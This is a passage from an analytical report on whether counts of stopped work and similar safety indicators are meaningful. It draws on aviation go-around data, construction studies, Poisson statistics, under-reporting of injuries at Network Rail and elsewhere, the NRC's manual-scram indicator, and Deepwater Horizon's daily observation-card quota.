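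Flight data avoid the problem of unrecorded stops and let an airline calculate the formula's *f*, the share of warranted halts that happen. The industry's *f* is about 3 to 5 percent, far below even the 15 percent at the invented site B. A raw count of go-arounds would hide this. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), Greg Marshall, a vice president, said that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon about 3 percent of those. At these rates, an airline with 10,000 approaches would have only 12 go-arounds from unstable approaches. Its managers might conclude that the crews were flying well, even though 388 unstable approaches had ended in a landing.

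This airline can halve its unstable landings either by training crews to fly steadier approaches or by persuading them to go around more often.

| Airline with 10,000 approaches | Unstable approaches | Go-arounds from them | Unstable landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Marshall's rates | 400 | 12 | 388 |
| Half as many unstable approaches | 200 | 6 | 194 |
| Crews go around from just over half of them | 400 | 206 | 194 |

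Both methods leave 194 unstable landings, but the number of go-arounds falls by half under one and rises about 17-fold under the other. In the first case, crews still abandon 3 percent of unstable approaches, so the airline needs to know the number of unstable approaches as well as this percentage.

The ratio also doesn't show why crews continue an unstable approach. To find out, the project's researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. Those who had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years were randomly assigned one kind of event to recall. Pilots who recalled a landing rated the instability as less risky, at 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who recalled a go-around. Only 4 percent of one group and 7 percent of the other said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, and both groups expected the company to support a go-around.

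So fear of the employer, which kept workers quiet on the Black Elk platform, doesn't seem to be the main cause here. Most of the pilots who landed probably knew something was wrong and thought they could manage it. But the events had happened about three years earlier on average, and landing safely may have led pilots to remember the approach as less risky than it was. Blajev and Curtis also blame management. They found that airlines generally tolerate unstable landings, and fewer than half of the pilots who recalled one thought they would be reprimanded for it. The low ratio in this case reflects a shared culture of accepting the risk, which a firm would need to tackle differently from fear.

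### How good is the aviation denominator?

An airline still has to decide which approaches count as unstable. Most policies call for a go-around when the aircraft exceeds any one limit. According to Blajev and Curtis, airlines' monitoring programs flagged an approach only when it exceeded more than one limit, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's shared data program required more than two. An approach that exceeded exactly two limits would therefore be unstable under the policy and in the airline's data, but stable in the FAA program's data.

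This makes newer figures hard to compare with the old ones. A US joint safety team, ALG JSAIT, found that 97 percent of approaches in American airspace are stable, compared with the Foundation's figure of 96 percent worldwide. That difference of one percentage point would mean a quarter fewer unstable approaches. American crews may fly more stable approaches, or differing definitions may explain the entire gap.

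It is harder to say whether every unstable approach warrants a halt. Pilots in the survey tended to think the criteria were unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis partly agreed. They warned that the Foundation's existing guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and proposed new guidelines for airlines to try. If many unstable approaches are harmless, then an *f* of 3 percent makes the crews look more reckless than they are. But some of the pilots' answers support going around. Those who recalled an unstable landing leaned towards agreeing that they shouldn't have continued, at about 4.2 out of 6, while those who recalled a go-around had very few regrets, at 1.4.

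The denominator also leaves out some landings that crews should have abandoned. In 16 years of data on aircraft that ran off the runway while landing, just over half had flown a fully stable approach and got into trouble only in the last moments. A crew that fails to go around in that situation doesn't lower its airline's ratio.

Going around has its own risks, such as losing control of the aircraft during the climb. Pilots reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a performance limit. At that rate, the invented airline would have about 20 such events per 10,000 approaches if its crews went around from half of their unstable approaches, and fewer than one if they flew steadier approaches. An airline whose crews follow the rule every time may therefore be less safe than one whose crews rarely need to go around.

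## Do stop-work counts predict accidents?

Nobody seems to have shown that stop-work counts predict accidents. No published study appears to have properly compared counts from a set of workplaces with the accidents that followed. Havinga and colleagues didn't compare the water crews' stops with later accidents. The nearest evidence concerns other leading indicators, such as inspections and safety meetings, and it is fairly weak.

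### What a proper test would need

To show that stop-work counts predict accidents, a study would have to measure the counts before the harm occurs. An accident can itself raise the count, because managers often urge people to speak up afterwards. Injuries will then tend to fall back towards their usual level, since an especially bad month is usually partly bad luck, and the extra stops will seem to have reduced them.

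The measure of harm would also have to be independent of the count. If the same supervisors collect the stop cards and the injury reports, their reporting habits affect both numbers. A death or an emergency hospital admission is harder to leave out of the records than a cut hand.

Researchers would need to allow for exposure, meaning the hours worked and how dangerous the work was. A site with more workers or more work at height will tend to have both more stops and more injuries.

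Finally, the data would have to include enough stops and injuries to distinguish a real link from chance. This condition is the hardest to meet, because well-run sites have few injuries.

### Ten practices on 28 building projects

The Construction Industry Institute's *Measuring Safety Performance with Active Safety Leading Indicators* (2012) is a well-documented attempt to find measures that predict injuries. The institute, whose members are mostly large companies, listed 104 safety practices that a firm can set up before building starts, then interviewed staff from 57 American projects about which ones they used. Among the 28 projects that had accumulated at least 50,000 hours of work, it compared the recordable injury rates of those that used each practice with the rates of those that didn't.

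Ten practices were linked to lower injury rates, including a minimum ratio of safety professionals to workers, foremen who helped write policy, and a program in which workers observed one another. The observation program is the closest of these to an intervention, and projects that had it averaged 1.16 fewer recordable injuries per 200,000 hours. But the interviewers asked only whether the program existed, not how many observations workers made or whether they stopped any jobs. The team couldn't test stop-work policies because every project had one.

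The team then scored each project by how many of the ten practices it used. Projects with three or four averaged 2.86 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours, while those with nine or ten averaged 0.43. But the team had chosen the ten because they were associated with low injury rates on these same projects, so projects with more of them would tend to have fewer injuries even if some had been picked by luck. About 80 of the practices studied varied between projects, so at the usual 5 percent threshold we would expect about four to pass by chance. The largest difference, 5.37 injuries, was between projects where the owner reviewed and approved the safety plan and those where the owner didn't. Since 97 percent of projects did this, the comparison probably rests on a single project that didn't. A fairer test would score a new set of projects on the same ten practices.

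The study also didn't test whether the practices predicted later injuries, because the team recorded the practices and injuries together, when the projects were on average 55 percent complete. A wealthy, careful contractor may have both more safety staff and fewer injuries without one causing the other.

A stop-work count would belong to the institute's other group, the "active" indicators that a firm measures during construction. The evidence for these is weaker still. Subcommittees of the 25-person research team proposed and ranked them from experience, then the team compared their choices with findings from visits to 19 sites and reports from 14 award-winning projects. Those projects came from very large companies with low injury rates. The team had no badly run projects for comparison, so it couldn't tell whether successful projects measured anything that unsuccessful ones didn't. The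 institute called the work "largely an exploratory study".

### Counts of inspections and safety talks

In *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance* (2019), Versteeg, Bigelow and colleagues used counts from the records of 47 projects that a contractor in Ontario had completed between 2012 and 2016. They tested whether projects with more site inspections or more toolbox talks (short safety meetings on site) had fewer injuries. Those projects did have fewer injuries, but the effects were very small, and only the links with first aid cases were statistically significant. The projects had too few injuries for a firmer answer, and the researchers concluded that most single employers would have the same problem.

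A 2017 study by Lingard and colleagues followed 11 leading indicators through a five-year construction project in Australia. More toolbox talks led to fewer injuries over the first four months, but injuries then led to more toolbox talks over the next two. None of the indicators was related to the recordable injury rate in the simple way the researchers had expected. Stop-work counts could easily behave like the toolbox talks, since a crew that has just seen somebody hurt will probably stop work more readily. Quarterly counts of stops and injuries might then rise together, even if each stop made an injury less likely.

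### Counting safety activities or rating their quality

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder think counting itself is part of the problem. They run the Construction Safety Research Alliance (CSRA), which is funded by its member companies. *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 72 members, in which 47 percent used the quantity of safety activities as a measure and 29 percent rated their quality. Some companies had also extended their programs for preventing serious injuries to cover reports of stopped jobs.

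The difference between counting an activity and rating its quality is clearest with the pre-job brief, the meeting at which a crew discusses hazards before starting a task. A firm can count 20 briefs in a week even if the foreman read from a sheet at every one. To rate their quality, somebody has to attend and check, for example, whether the whole crew took part. One company in the survey that rated its briefs averaged 65 percent, and the ratings identified a weakness that a count would have missed in how crews discussed stop-work authority.

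*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026), by Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, reports that a 2019 review by Alruqi and Hallowell identified the frequency of briefs and inspections as stable predictors of injury rates. But it also cites a 2024 review by Golabchi and colleagues in arguing that firms rely too much on such frequencies, which can hide weaknesses in how they manage safety. Both could be true, because a firm that never inspects anything may have more injuries, while a firm that doubles an already adequate number of inspections may gain little.

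Bayona and colleagues then ran a test that comes closer to the standard than the others. Over three months in 2024, trained assessors from utilities and construction companies rated the quality of pre-job briefs, using a 15-item checklist that included whether the crew discussed stopping work if something unexpected came up. They also assessed the share of high-energy hazards, such as falls from more than four feet, that had a direct control. A direct control is a safeguard, such as a fall arrest system, that still works when somebody makes a mistake. The researchers compared both scores with the companies' injuries over the following four months, adjusting for hours worked.

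A company had about 3 percent fewer serious injuries and deaths for each extra percentage point of hazards with a direct control, but about 7 percent more for each extra point scored for the quality of its briefs. The researchers suggest that companies with better briefs may report serious injuries more fully. Neither score predicted the overall recordable rate.

Neither result is strong evidence. The 31 companies that took part had 106 serious injuries and deaths in 22 months, or only about 19 in four months if they were evenly spread, and the final sample had only 27 companies. The companies were volunteers, and most of the assessors worked for the companies they assessed. The researchers also compared two scores with six types of injury, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

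Still, for the measure associated with fewer serious injuries, assessors looked for hazards both with and without controls, which gave it a denominator. A stop-work equivalent would require assessors to look for jobs that should have stopped but didn't. The result for briefs also shows that a quality score can fail to predict injuries, so it is too early to assume that rating each stop would make a stop-work count predictive.

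### When injury records are incomplete

Bayona and colleagues' explanation for the briefs points to a circular problem in testing whether a leading indicator predicts harm. Researchers compare the indicator with recorded injuries, but workers and managers don't report every injury, often because they fear the consequences. If openness affects both the indicator and the injury count, the comparison can give the wrong answer.

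Take two invented sites with the same hours and the same kind of work.

| | Open site | Fearful site |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stops | 100 | 30 |
| Actual injuries | 10 | 20 |
| Share of injuries reported | 90% | 30% |
| Recorded injuries | 9 | 6 |

The open site actually has more stops and half as many injuries, but its records show more stops and more injuries. A researcher with only those records might conclude that stopping work was useless or even harmful. The opposite error is also possible. If managers demand stop cards and discourage injury reports, the records will show many stops and few injuries, so the count will appear to predict safety even though nothing has become safer.

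Data from Oguz Erkal and colleagues may show how much reporting affects injury rates. They studied 29 companies over 2.43 billion hours of work from 2018 to 2024. Thirteen of the companies had played down the recordable injury rate and considered other measures, and the other 16 hadn't. Recordable injuries at the 13 companies rose by 0.35 per 200,000 hours relative to the others, which is about 30 percent of their earlier average of 1.16. The researchers think the work probably didn't become more dangerous, and that people reported minor injuries more often once there was less pressure to keep the number down.

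In the same report, they examined the Energy Wheel, which helps crews spot hazards by thinking about sources of energy such as gravity and electricity. Among 27 companies, recordable injuries fell by about 43 percent at those that adopted it, and this time the researchers took the change as a sign of safer work. Either reading may be correct, and the researchers say neither result proves causation. But if a rise can mean better reporting and a fall can mean better safety, the injury rate can't show that a program has failed. The researchers would need a separate check on reporting, such as comparing injury logs with medical records.

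CDC's *What Measures Can Companies Use to Evaluate Safety Management Practices* describes a similar puzzle in a study comparing employers' questionnaire answers with workers' compensation claims. Some practices that should have made work safer were associated with higher claim rates, perhaps because they encouraged workers to report discomfort early, before it became serious. The employers' answers may also have been unreliable. On every scale item, more than 15 percent of employers gave themselves the highest rating, possibly because they knew the compensation bureau could see their replies. Compensation claims come from a separate system, but workers still have to file them, so using them doesn't remove the reporting problem.

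Another difficulty is that an injury needing only first aid doesn't count as recordable. The Construction Industry Institute's ten practices included an on-site medical facility and a first aid log. Treating more injuries on site could lower the recordable rate without preventing any injuries. The facility may have helped workers in ways the rate doesn't show, but it isn't good evidence that measures of safety activity predict accidents.

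Researchers could avoid much of this by counting only deaths, but these are too rare for most studies.

### How much chance affects a small count

Even with perfect reporting, small counts vary a lot by chance. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and concluded that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the recordable injury rate (TRIR) was random. A company's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. The paper also found no association between recordable injuries and deaths, though deaths are so rare that a real link would be easy to miss. If there is no link, a stop-work count that predicted recordable injuries might still not predict deaths.

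Hallowell and colleagues give the total hours worked as 3.26 trillion, which must be wrong, because each of the ten companies would have needed about 11 million full-time employees. They may have meant billion, which would be about 11,000 employees each. The calculations below don't depend on this total.

Hallowell and his co-authors treated injuries as following a Poisson distribution. This gives the probability of each possible number of events when the events are rare, independent of one another and equally likely in any hour. The journal version, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), includes the formula:

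> probability of exactly *N* events = *λ*^*N* × *e*^(−*λ*) / *N*!

Here *λ* is the average number of events expected in the period, *e* is about 2.718, and *N*! means *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1. Suppose a company's true average is one injury per 200,000 hours. Any period of that length has a 37 percent chance of no injuries, a 37 percent chance of exactly one and a 26 percent chance of two or more. A manager who praises the crew after a period with no injuries and disciplines it after a period with two could easily be reacting to luck.

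The same reasoning applies to stops. Suppose one site records 4 stops and another records 9 in the same number of hours. The second count is more than twice the first, but each is only a sample of what might have happened at that site, so we want the range of underlying averages that could reasonably have produced it. The usual choice is a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that captures the true average at least 95 percent of the time.

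| Recorded stops | 95% interval for the underlying average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 |

The intervals for 4 and 9 overlap a great deal, but overlap alone doesn't show whether two sites differ, so it is better to compare them directly. If both had the same underlying rate, each of the 13 stops would be equally likely to come from either site, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4, in either direction, would then be about 27%.

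More data would help. If each site kept its current rate for three times as many hours, they would record 12 and 27 stops, and the probability of such an uneven split arising by chance would fall to about 0.02. But collecting that data might take three years instead of one, and the work and the crew could change considerably in that time.

A count of zero is especially easy to misread. It is compatible with an average as high as about 3.7 stops per period, since a site with that average still has a 2.5 percent chance of recording none. A site that averages two stops a quarter would record none in about one quarter in seven. A manager who sees that zero might think that workers have become afraid to speak up, or that the site has become perfectly safe, even though nothing has changed.

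Chance variation is proportionally smaller in large pooled totals. The North Sea e-obs total of about 160 stopped jobs a month would usually vary by chance by no more than about 25 in either direction. The average organisation in the scheme had only about eight stops a month, and even if that average never changed, its monthly count would usually fall anywhere from 3 to 14. The total could therefore reveal a trend across the industry even though monthly differences between organisations would mostly reflect chance.

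### When stops come in clusters

These calculations assume that stops are independent, but they often aren't. A storm can stop six lifts in one afternoon, and a faulty batch of harnesses can stop work for every crew that received them. A stand-down can add many cards at once.

Suppose the 9 stops in the example came from three such events, with three cards each. With only three independent events, the 95 percent interval for the underlying average widens from about 4–17 stops to about 2–26. Analysts could reduce the problem by reading the cards and grouping those that share a cause.

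Chance variation in injury counts also limits any study that compares stops with injuries. Suppose two groups of offshore sites work equal hours, but workers stop work often in one group and rarely in the other. The group with few stops has 0.47 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours, the rate in US waters in 2025, and the other group's true rate is 20 percent lower. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, researchers would need about 640 injuries across both groups. That would take roughly 300 million hours, or more than four years of all the offshore work in US waters.

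If frequent stopping were associated with half as many injuries, about 75 injuries would be enough to detect the link. The whole US offshore industry has about that many in seven months. A study of many companies could therefore probably detect a very strong link, but a single company would struggle to detect even that.

Detecting a change in deaths would take far more data. At the drilling industry's 2024 rate of eight deaths in 418 million hours worked, researchers would need about 5 billion hours, or roughly 12 years of the industry's reports, to detect even a halving of the death rate. The true total would be higher because one explosion can kill several people, so deaths come in clusters.

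## What happens when a high count is held against people?

When people can lose money, work or their reputation over a high count, they have a reason to keep it low, and leaving an event out is usually easier than preventing it. The best evidence comes from injury counts, because investigators can sometimes check them against other figures. There is much less evidence on counts of stopped work, though American nuclear regulators did debate whether counting shutdowns would discourage operators from shutting down reactors.

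### Small omissions along the chain

A report of an injury on a contractor's site usually passes through several people. The worker tells a supervisor, the supervisor decides what kind of injury it was, and the contractor reports it to the client, who may look at the total before awarding the next contract. In simplified form:

> recorded injuries = injuries × share workers report × share supervisors classify correctly × share the company passes on

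Suppose that 100 injuries should count and that a fifth of them drop out at each stage. Workers report 80, supervisors classify 64 of those correctly, and the company passes on about 51. The recorded rate has fallen by almost half, but the site is as dangerous as before. It may become more dangerous, because managers can't fix hazards they never hear about and will see a falling rate that suggests their safety program is working.

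All of this can happen without anyone ordering it, because the worker may want to keep getting overtime, the supervisor may want a clean record for the team, and the contractor may want to keep the client.

### The missing injuries at Network Rail

In 2010, British employers had to report both "major" injuries, such as amputations and most broken bones, and "lost-time" injuries, which keep a worker from full normal duties for more than three days in a row. Less serious injuries normally outnumber serious ones. But in April that year, Britain's rail regulator noticed that Network Rail, which runs most of the country's railway track, and its contractors were reporting only about one lost-time injury for every major one, compared with about three in 2005.

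Network Rail's chairman asked RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimated that maintenance teams and infrastructure projects had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries over five years, or 37 to 42 percent of the true total.

They got this figure by assuming that there should have been 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for every major one. British construction companies reported only about two, and at that ratio fewer than 300 would be missing. But the higher ratio seems reasonable, since Network Rail's own maintenance teams had exceeded three in 2005/06, and construction companies probably under-report too. When Network Rail went back through its old records case by case, it could identify only 76 more lost-time injuries. It explained that the records often lacked detail and it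 was too late to ask the people involved.

In mid-2010, Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on the reporting rules and began checking accident reports more closely. The most convincing evidence comes from RSSB's comparison of the following 24 weeks with the same weeks of the previous year.

| | 2009 | 2010, after the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries reported, including lost-time injuries | 835 | 801 |
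| Those classified as lost-time injuries | 32 | 82 |

People reported slightly fewer injuries than before, but managers classified more than twice as many of them as lost-time injuries. Many such injuries had probably been in the company's records all along, in a category that didn't affect the rate, since the work is unlikely to have suddenly become so much more dangerous. The comparison can't show how many injuries workers never reported, because these would be missing from both years.

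### Silence, reclassification and pressure from clients

Workers had several reasons to keep quiet. Some told RSSB that certain managers gave less overtime or worse shifts to people who reported accidents. After repeated reorganisations, staff also feared that anybody who "rocked the boat" would be the first made redundant. Under the attendance policy, three absences in six months could start a process that ended in dismissal. Managers could disregard absences caused by accidents, but workers generally believed that a work injury counted against them just as an illness did. A worker with a sprain could struggle on with help from colleagues, or say nothing if the next few days were already days off.

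A supervisor can take an injury out of the rate without hiding it. At Network Rail, managers often left out injuries to people who had returned on light duties, although these still counted if the person couldn't do their full job. They attributed other injuries to an old back or knee problem. Some of these omissions were honest errors. The accident form asked how many days the person had lost, and the database marked an injury as reportable only if the answer was more than three, so it missed people on light duties. But once an injury was recorded as minor, managers had little desire to review it.

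The company had given them reasons not to. From October 2007, it ranked its 40 maintenance units in a safety league table. In 2008/09, a unit gained 5 points for reporting an accident in which nobody lost time, and lost 50 for a reportable lost-time injury. Units could also earn certificates for long periods without a reportable injury. The following year, the certificate for 365 days was worth 10 points per member of staff, so an average unit of 430 people could miss out on 4,300 points because of one badly timed injury. The ten lowest-ranked units had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance.

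Network Rail later recalculated the 2009/10 table without the points for injuries and certificates. The top and bottom units kept their places, and no unit fell by more than nine. But the unit that fell furthest, from 29th to 38th, would have been among the ten that had to explain themselves. Frontline staff thought that injuries affected the ranking more than anything else, although managers' safety tours contributed about 40 percent of the average score. People respond to the penalty they think they face, and most staff could not work out the real one because the table was too complicated.

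Supervisors also had to travel to London to see the director after a reportable injury in their team. These meetings seem to have been general discussions with other supervisors, but those summoned expected a reprimand, and for some the journey alone was a reason not to report. Staff noticed that senior managers' first question after an accident changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

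Contractors had more to lose, because Network Rail looked at their accident rates before giving them work and set targets for the largest ones. In 2006 it suspended Carillion, a big construction company, from bidding for new work because of poor safety performance. Four track-renewal contractors also shared a bonus that depended partly on their accident rates, and RSSB calculated that a change of position could cost one of them perhaps £100,000 in a good year.

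The injury ratios broadly fit this account. The infrastructure projects, where most of the injured worked for contractors, already had a low ratio in 2005/06. The ratio for the maintenance teams, who were mostly Network Rail's own staff, fell clearly only after the league table began.

| Lost-time injuries per major injury | Maintenance | Infrastructure projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
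| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 24 weeks of 2010, after the briefing | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The timing doesn't prove that the league table was responsible, because the company was also reorganising and had been awarding the injury-free certificates since 2006.

### Why bonuses were not the main cause

RSSB didn't think personal bonuses were a significant cause of the under-reporting. Network Rail's bonus formulas didn't include the accident rate, though the rate could affect some managers' ratings, and the board committee that set bonuses could take safety into account. A person at one contractor described a company bonus that dropped by 10 to 15 percent after a single reportable accident, but RSSB couldn't examine every contractor's scheme. For most people at Network Rail, a reprimand, a bad shift or a low place in the ranking seems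 to have mattered more than a bonus. So a firm could remove safety figures from its pay formula and still have much the same under-reporting.

RSSB found no evidence that directors had told anyone to hide injuries. The directors believed the accident rate was falling because of better equipment, better working practices and the league tables themselves. Even so, RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, whether by frontline staff, managers or contractors. This conclusion is less certain than the evidence that injuries were missing, because it rests largely on 81 interviews and 36 usable contacts through a confidential line, which RSSB didn't treat as a representative sample. People with a complaint are more likely to call such a line. But some line managers had deliberately kept the notice about the line from their staff, so RSSB probably heard from fewer people than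 it should have.

In a statement from Network Rail (2011), acting chief executive Peter Henderson promised to use the findings in a new safety plan. The company had already removed the points for injuries from its league table.

### Texas City and the American evidence

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. After the explosion, an independent panel found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions.

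The link between these two facts, which are often told together, is fairly loose. The bonus depended on injuries, whereas the panel's finding concerned reports of risky conditions, which would not have raised the injury rate. Workers may have feared reprisals for reasons unrelated to the bonus. The case does show that a company can pay people for a low injury rate while they are afraid to report dangers that have not yet injured anyone.

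GAO had reported in October 2009 that incentive programs can discourage workers from reporting injuries. For the 2012 report, it looked for research on this effect and found very little. Of 26 sound American studies on workplace safety from 2001 to 2011, six evaluated incentive programs, and only two of those examined injury reporting. Neither found an effect, but one relied on the impressions of nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and those impressions may have been wrong. The other examined only programs that reward safe behavior, which give workers much less reason to hide an injury.

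GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials. Several thought that workers would hide injuries if the reward was large and the injury was minor or easy to conceal, especially if one report could cost the whole team its prize. They said researchers rarely have access to medical records and so can't identify the people who didn't report. GAO found one study, of a large retail chain, with evidence that drug tests after accidents discourage workers from reporting minor injuries.

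GAO then surveyed a representative sample of American manufacturers to find out how common these policies were in 2010.

| Policy | Estimated share of manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Discipline for unsafe behavior | 69% |
| Drug or alcohol tests after an incident | 56% |
| Rewards for low injury rates | 22% |
| Rewards for safe behavior, such as suggesting improvements | 14% |

Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 percent of those whose clients had asked for their injury rates rewarded workers for low rates, compared with 13 percent of the others. The sample was small, so the true gap could be much narrower. The gap may also reflect company size, since large manufacturers were more likely to offer such rewards and clients may ask them for their rates more often. Still, it makes sense that a supplier that could lose a contract over its injury rate would pass some of that pressure on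 to its workers.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, had been comparing employers' injury logs with medical records. By October 2011 it had inspected 264 worksites and found that almost half had errors that would have affected their official injury rates. Three-quarters had some kind of incentive program, disciplinary policy or testing after injuries. GAO's survey found such policies at about the same share of all manufacturers, so they weren't unusually common where the logs were wrong. Most of the mistakes were fairly minor, such as the wrong number of days off work.

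### The defence of incentives, and American law in 2012

Injury rates fell in three studies of incentive programs in GAO's review. Two of these combined rewards for low injury rates with rewards for safe behavior. The third tested the two kinds of reward separately and found that injuries fell only with the rewards for behavior. Workers may have reported fewer of their injuries, though, so these studies can't settle whether incentive programs make work safer.

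A better defence is that the effect depends on the workplace. GAO concluded that rewards for low injury rates may have no effect on reporting where the safety culture is good. RSSB similarly blamed the combination of targets and Network Rail's culture, and said that a mature company can treat a missed target as a chance to learn. It also heard about benefits, such as some supervisors feeling able to prioritise site inspections because of the league table, and workers being proud to wear the fleeces they had won for injury-free days.

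This may well be right, but if people report honestly only where the safety culture is already good, an outsider has to know about the culture before trusting a count as a measure of it.

American law in 2012 dealt with incentive programs only indirectly. Employers could not retaliate against workers for reporting injuries, and a worker who lost a bonus after reporting one could complain to OSHA. But the worker had to complain within 30 days, had no guarantee of anonymity, and could win a remedy only for that loss, while the program might continue. OSHA could also penalise an employer for leaving injuries out of its log, though inspectors differed on whether an incentive program made the offence worse.

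OSHA told GAO that it could potentially regulate incentive programs but had put other hazards first. Its 2000 ergonomics standard had required employers to make sure their policies didn't discourage reports of the injuries it covered, but Congress overturned the standard in 2001. In June 2011, OSHA barred rewards for low injury rates at worksites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. One regional office estimated that almost 20 percent of its participants were breaking the new policy. In March 2012, OSHA advised its regional officials that programs that discourage reporting may violate the laws on retaliation and record-keeping.

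### Would operators hesitate to shut down a reactor?

Penalizing people for stopping work can deter them from doing so, and dangerous jobs then go ahead more often, as in one of the cases at the invented site A. A penalty on injuries mostly distorts the record, because the injury has already happened.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem with scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of a reactor. Some are automatic, and operators start others by hand. The NRC uses the rate of unplanned scrams as a performance indicator:

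> scrams in the past four quarters ÷ critical hours in those quarters × 7,000

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 critical hours is about a year of operation at 80 percent availability. At a plant that runs for that long, each scram adds one to the number of scrams per 7,000 critical hours. If that number crosses a threshold, the NRC can increase its oversight.

In March 2000, less than three weeks before the new oversight system began, the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC not to count manual scrams because it feared that counting them would give operators a reason not to scram a reactor. NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000) records the commissioners' replies. Meserve, the chairman, answered that participants had discussed the matter at length while designing the indicator and had not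 been worried. He added that even the plants' owners seemed to disagree about it. Diaz, another commissioner, was more sympathetic. He wanted the NRC to look at what had led an operator to shut the reactor down, and not to restrict safety actions "by just the counting of manual scrams". All five commissioners agreed to keep counting manual scrams for the time being and to review the question.

Leaving manual scrams out of the count would have created its own loophole. An operator who saw an automatic scram coming could have scrammed the reactor by hand a moment earlier, and the event would not have been counted. The early shutdown would have been safe, but the NRC would have missed whatever was wrong with the plant.

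The industry then proposed a different measure, which the NRC agreed to test. Under the definition in NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram* (2000), a plant would count any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, by whatever method, if the reactor went from critical to shut down within 15 minutes. An operator would then gain nothing by using another quick shutdown method instead of a scram.

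A group of plants volunteered to report both measures for six months from October 2000 and recorded the same eight scrams under each. But when NRC staff applied the new definition to all 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000, they found 13 that it would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have fixed six of these, but a working group couldn't find one for the other seven. According to NRC's *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes* (2002), the agency kept the old indicator, with manual scrams included, after concluding that the replacement didn't resolve the worry about operators and would probably make unintended consequences more likely. The agency didn't explain why, but one possible reason is the time limit, since an operator could have kept a shutdown out of the count by taking 16 minutes.

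The trial couldn't show whether the worry was justified. Throughout the six months, the NRC kept judging the volunteers by the old indicator, so their operators had the same reason to avoid a manual scram as before. Eight scrams would also have been far too few to reveal a change in behavior. Neither of the NRC's two papers on the trial describes an operator delaying a scram to protect the figure, but such a case would be hard to find because a scram that didn't happen leaves no scram report.

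The indicator is still in use after a quarter of a century. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2025) lists it, and *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) confirms that it covers both manual and automatic scrams. Riti was writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, which had wanted manual scrams left out in 2000. The institute now wants to abolish a second indicator, which covers scrams with complications, partly because the main one already counts every unplanned scram. It also complains that plants keep having to ask what qualifies as a complication, which was the subject of four of the eight formal questions about the indicators since 2022. The industry seems to have accepted the count of manual scrams, though this doesn't prove that no operator ever hesitated to scram because of it.

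Reactor operators may also be less easily deterred from stopping work than other workers. According to Riti, the NRC follows up every unplanned scram, so a plant can't quietly reclassify one. If conditions get bad enough, automatic systems will shut the reactor down even if the operator holds back, and the scram will still be counted. No automatic system will stop the job for a worker on a scaffold, so a worker who says nothing keeps the count down.

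## What happens when a high count is rewarded?

A firm worried that workers are keeping quiet about dangers may reward them for stopping work, or require a set number of reports from each. The count will probably rise, since people can nearly always find something to write down, but managers learn more only if the extra reports describe real dangers. The best-known example comes from Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. The rig's owner, Transocean, required a card a day from its crew, recording safe and unsafe practices. Because the cards did not record stopped jobs, they are only a rough guide to how a stop-work count would change.

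### One card a day on Deepwater Horizon

Transocean ran a scheme called START (See, Think, Act, Reinforce, Track), in which workers watched one another, corrected anything unsafe and wrote down what they had seen. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, every Transocean worker on the rig had to submit a card each day and got 15 minutes per shift to fill it in. One worker got a card for entering an area without safety glasses. Workers also used cards to praise people for being properly tied off. The company listed START observations among its leading indicators.

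On the day of the explosion, 79 of the 126 people on board were Transocean employees, according to the law firm Parker Waichman. If they all obeyed the rule, they would have produced 79 cards a day, or about 2,400 a month, and spent a combined total of roughly 20 hours a day writing them. The daily total would have been 79 whether or not anybody spotted a serious hazard, so it would have shown only how many Transocean employees were on board. Any large total of observations, such as the 1.67 million that Baker Hughes presented, is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether workers had a quota.

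Crew members complained that the daily rule produced unnecessary observations, which made real concerns easier to miss. They also said that safety meetings dealt with how many cards people had filled in, not with what they had written on them. Some hesitated to write honest cards, and one worker told the Board that he had seen people fired over a bad card. A worker who has to hand in a card every day but doesn't want to get a colleague fired can write something harmless.

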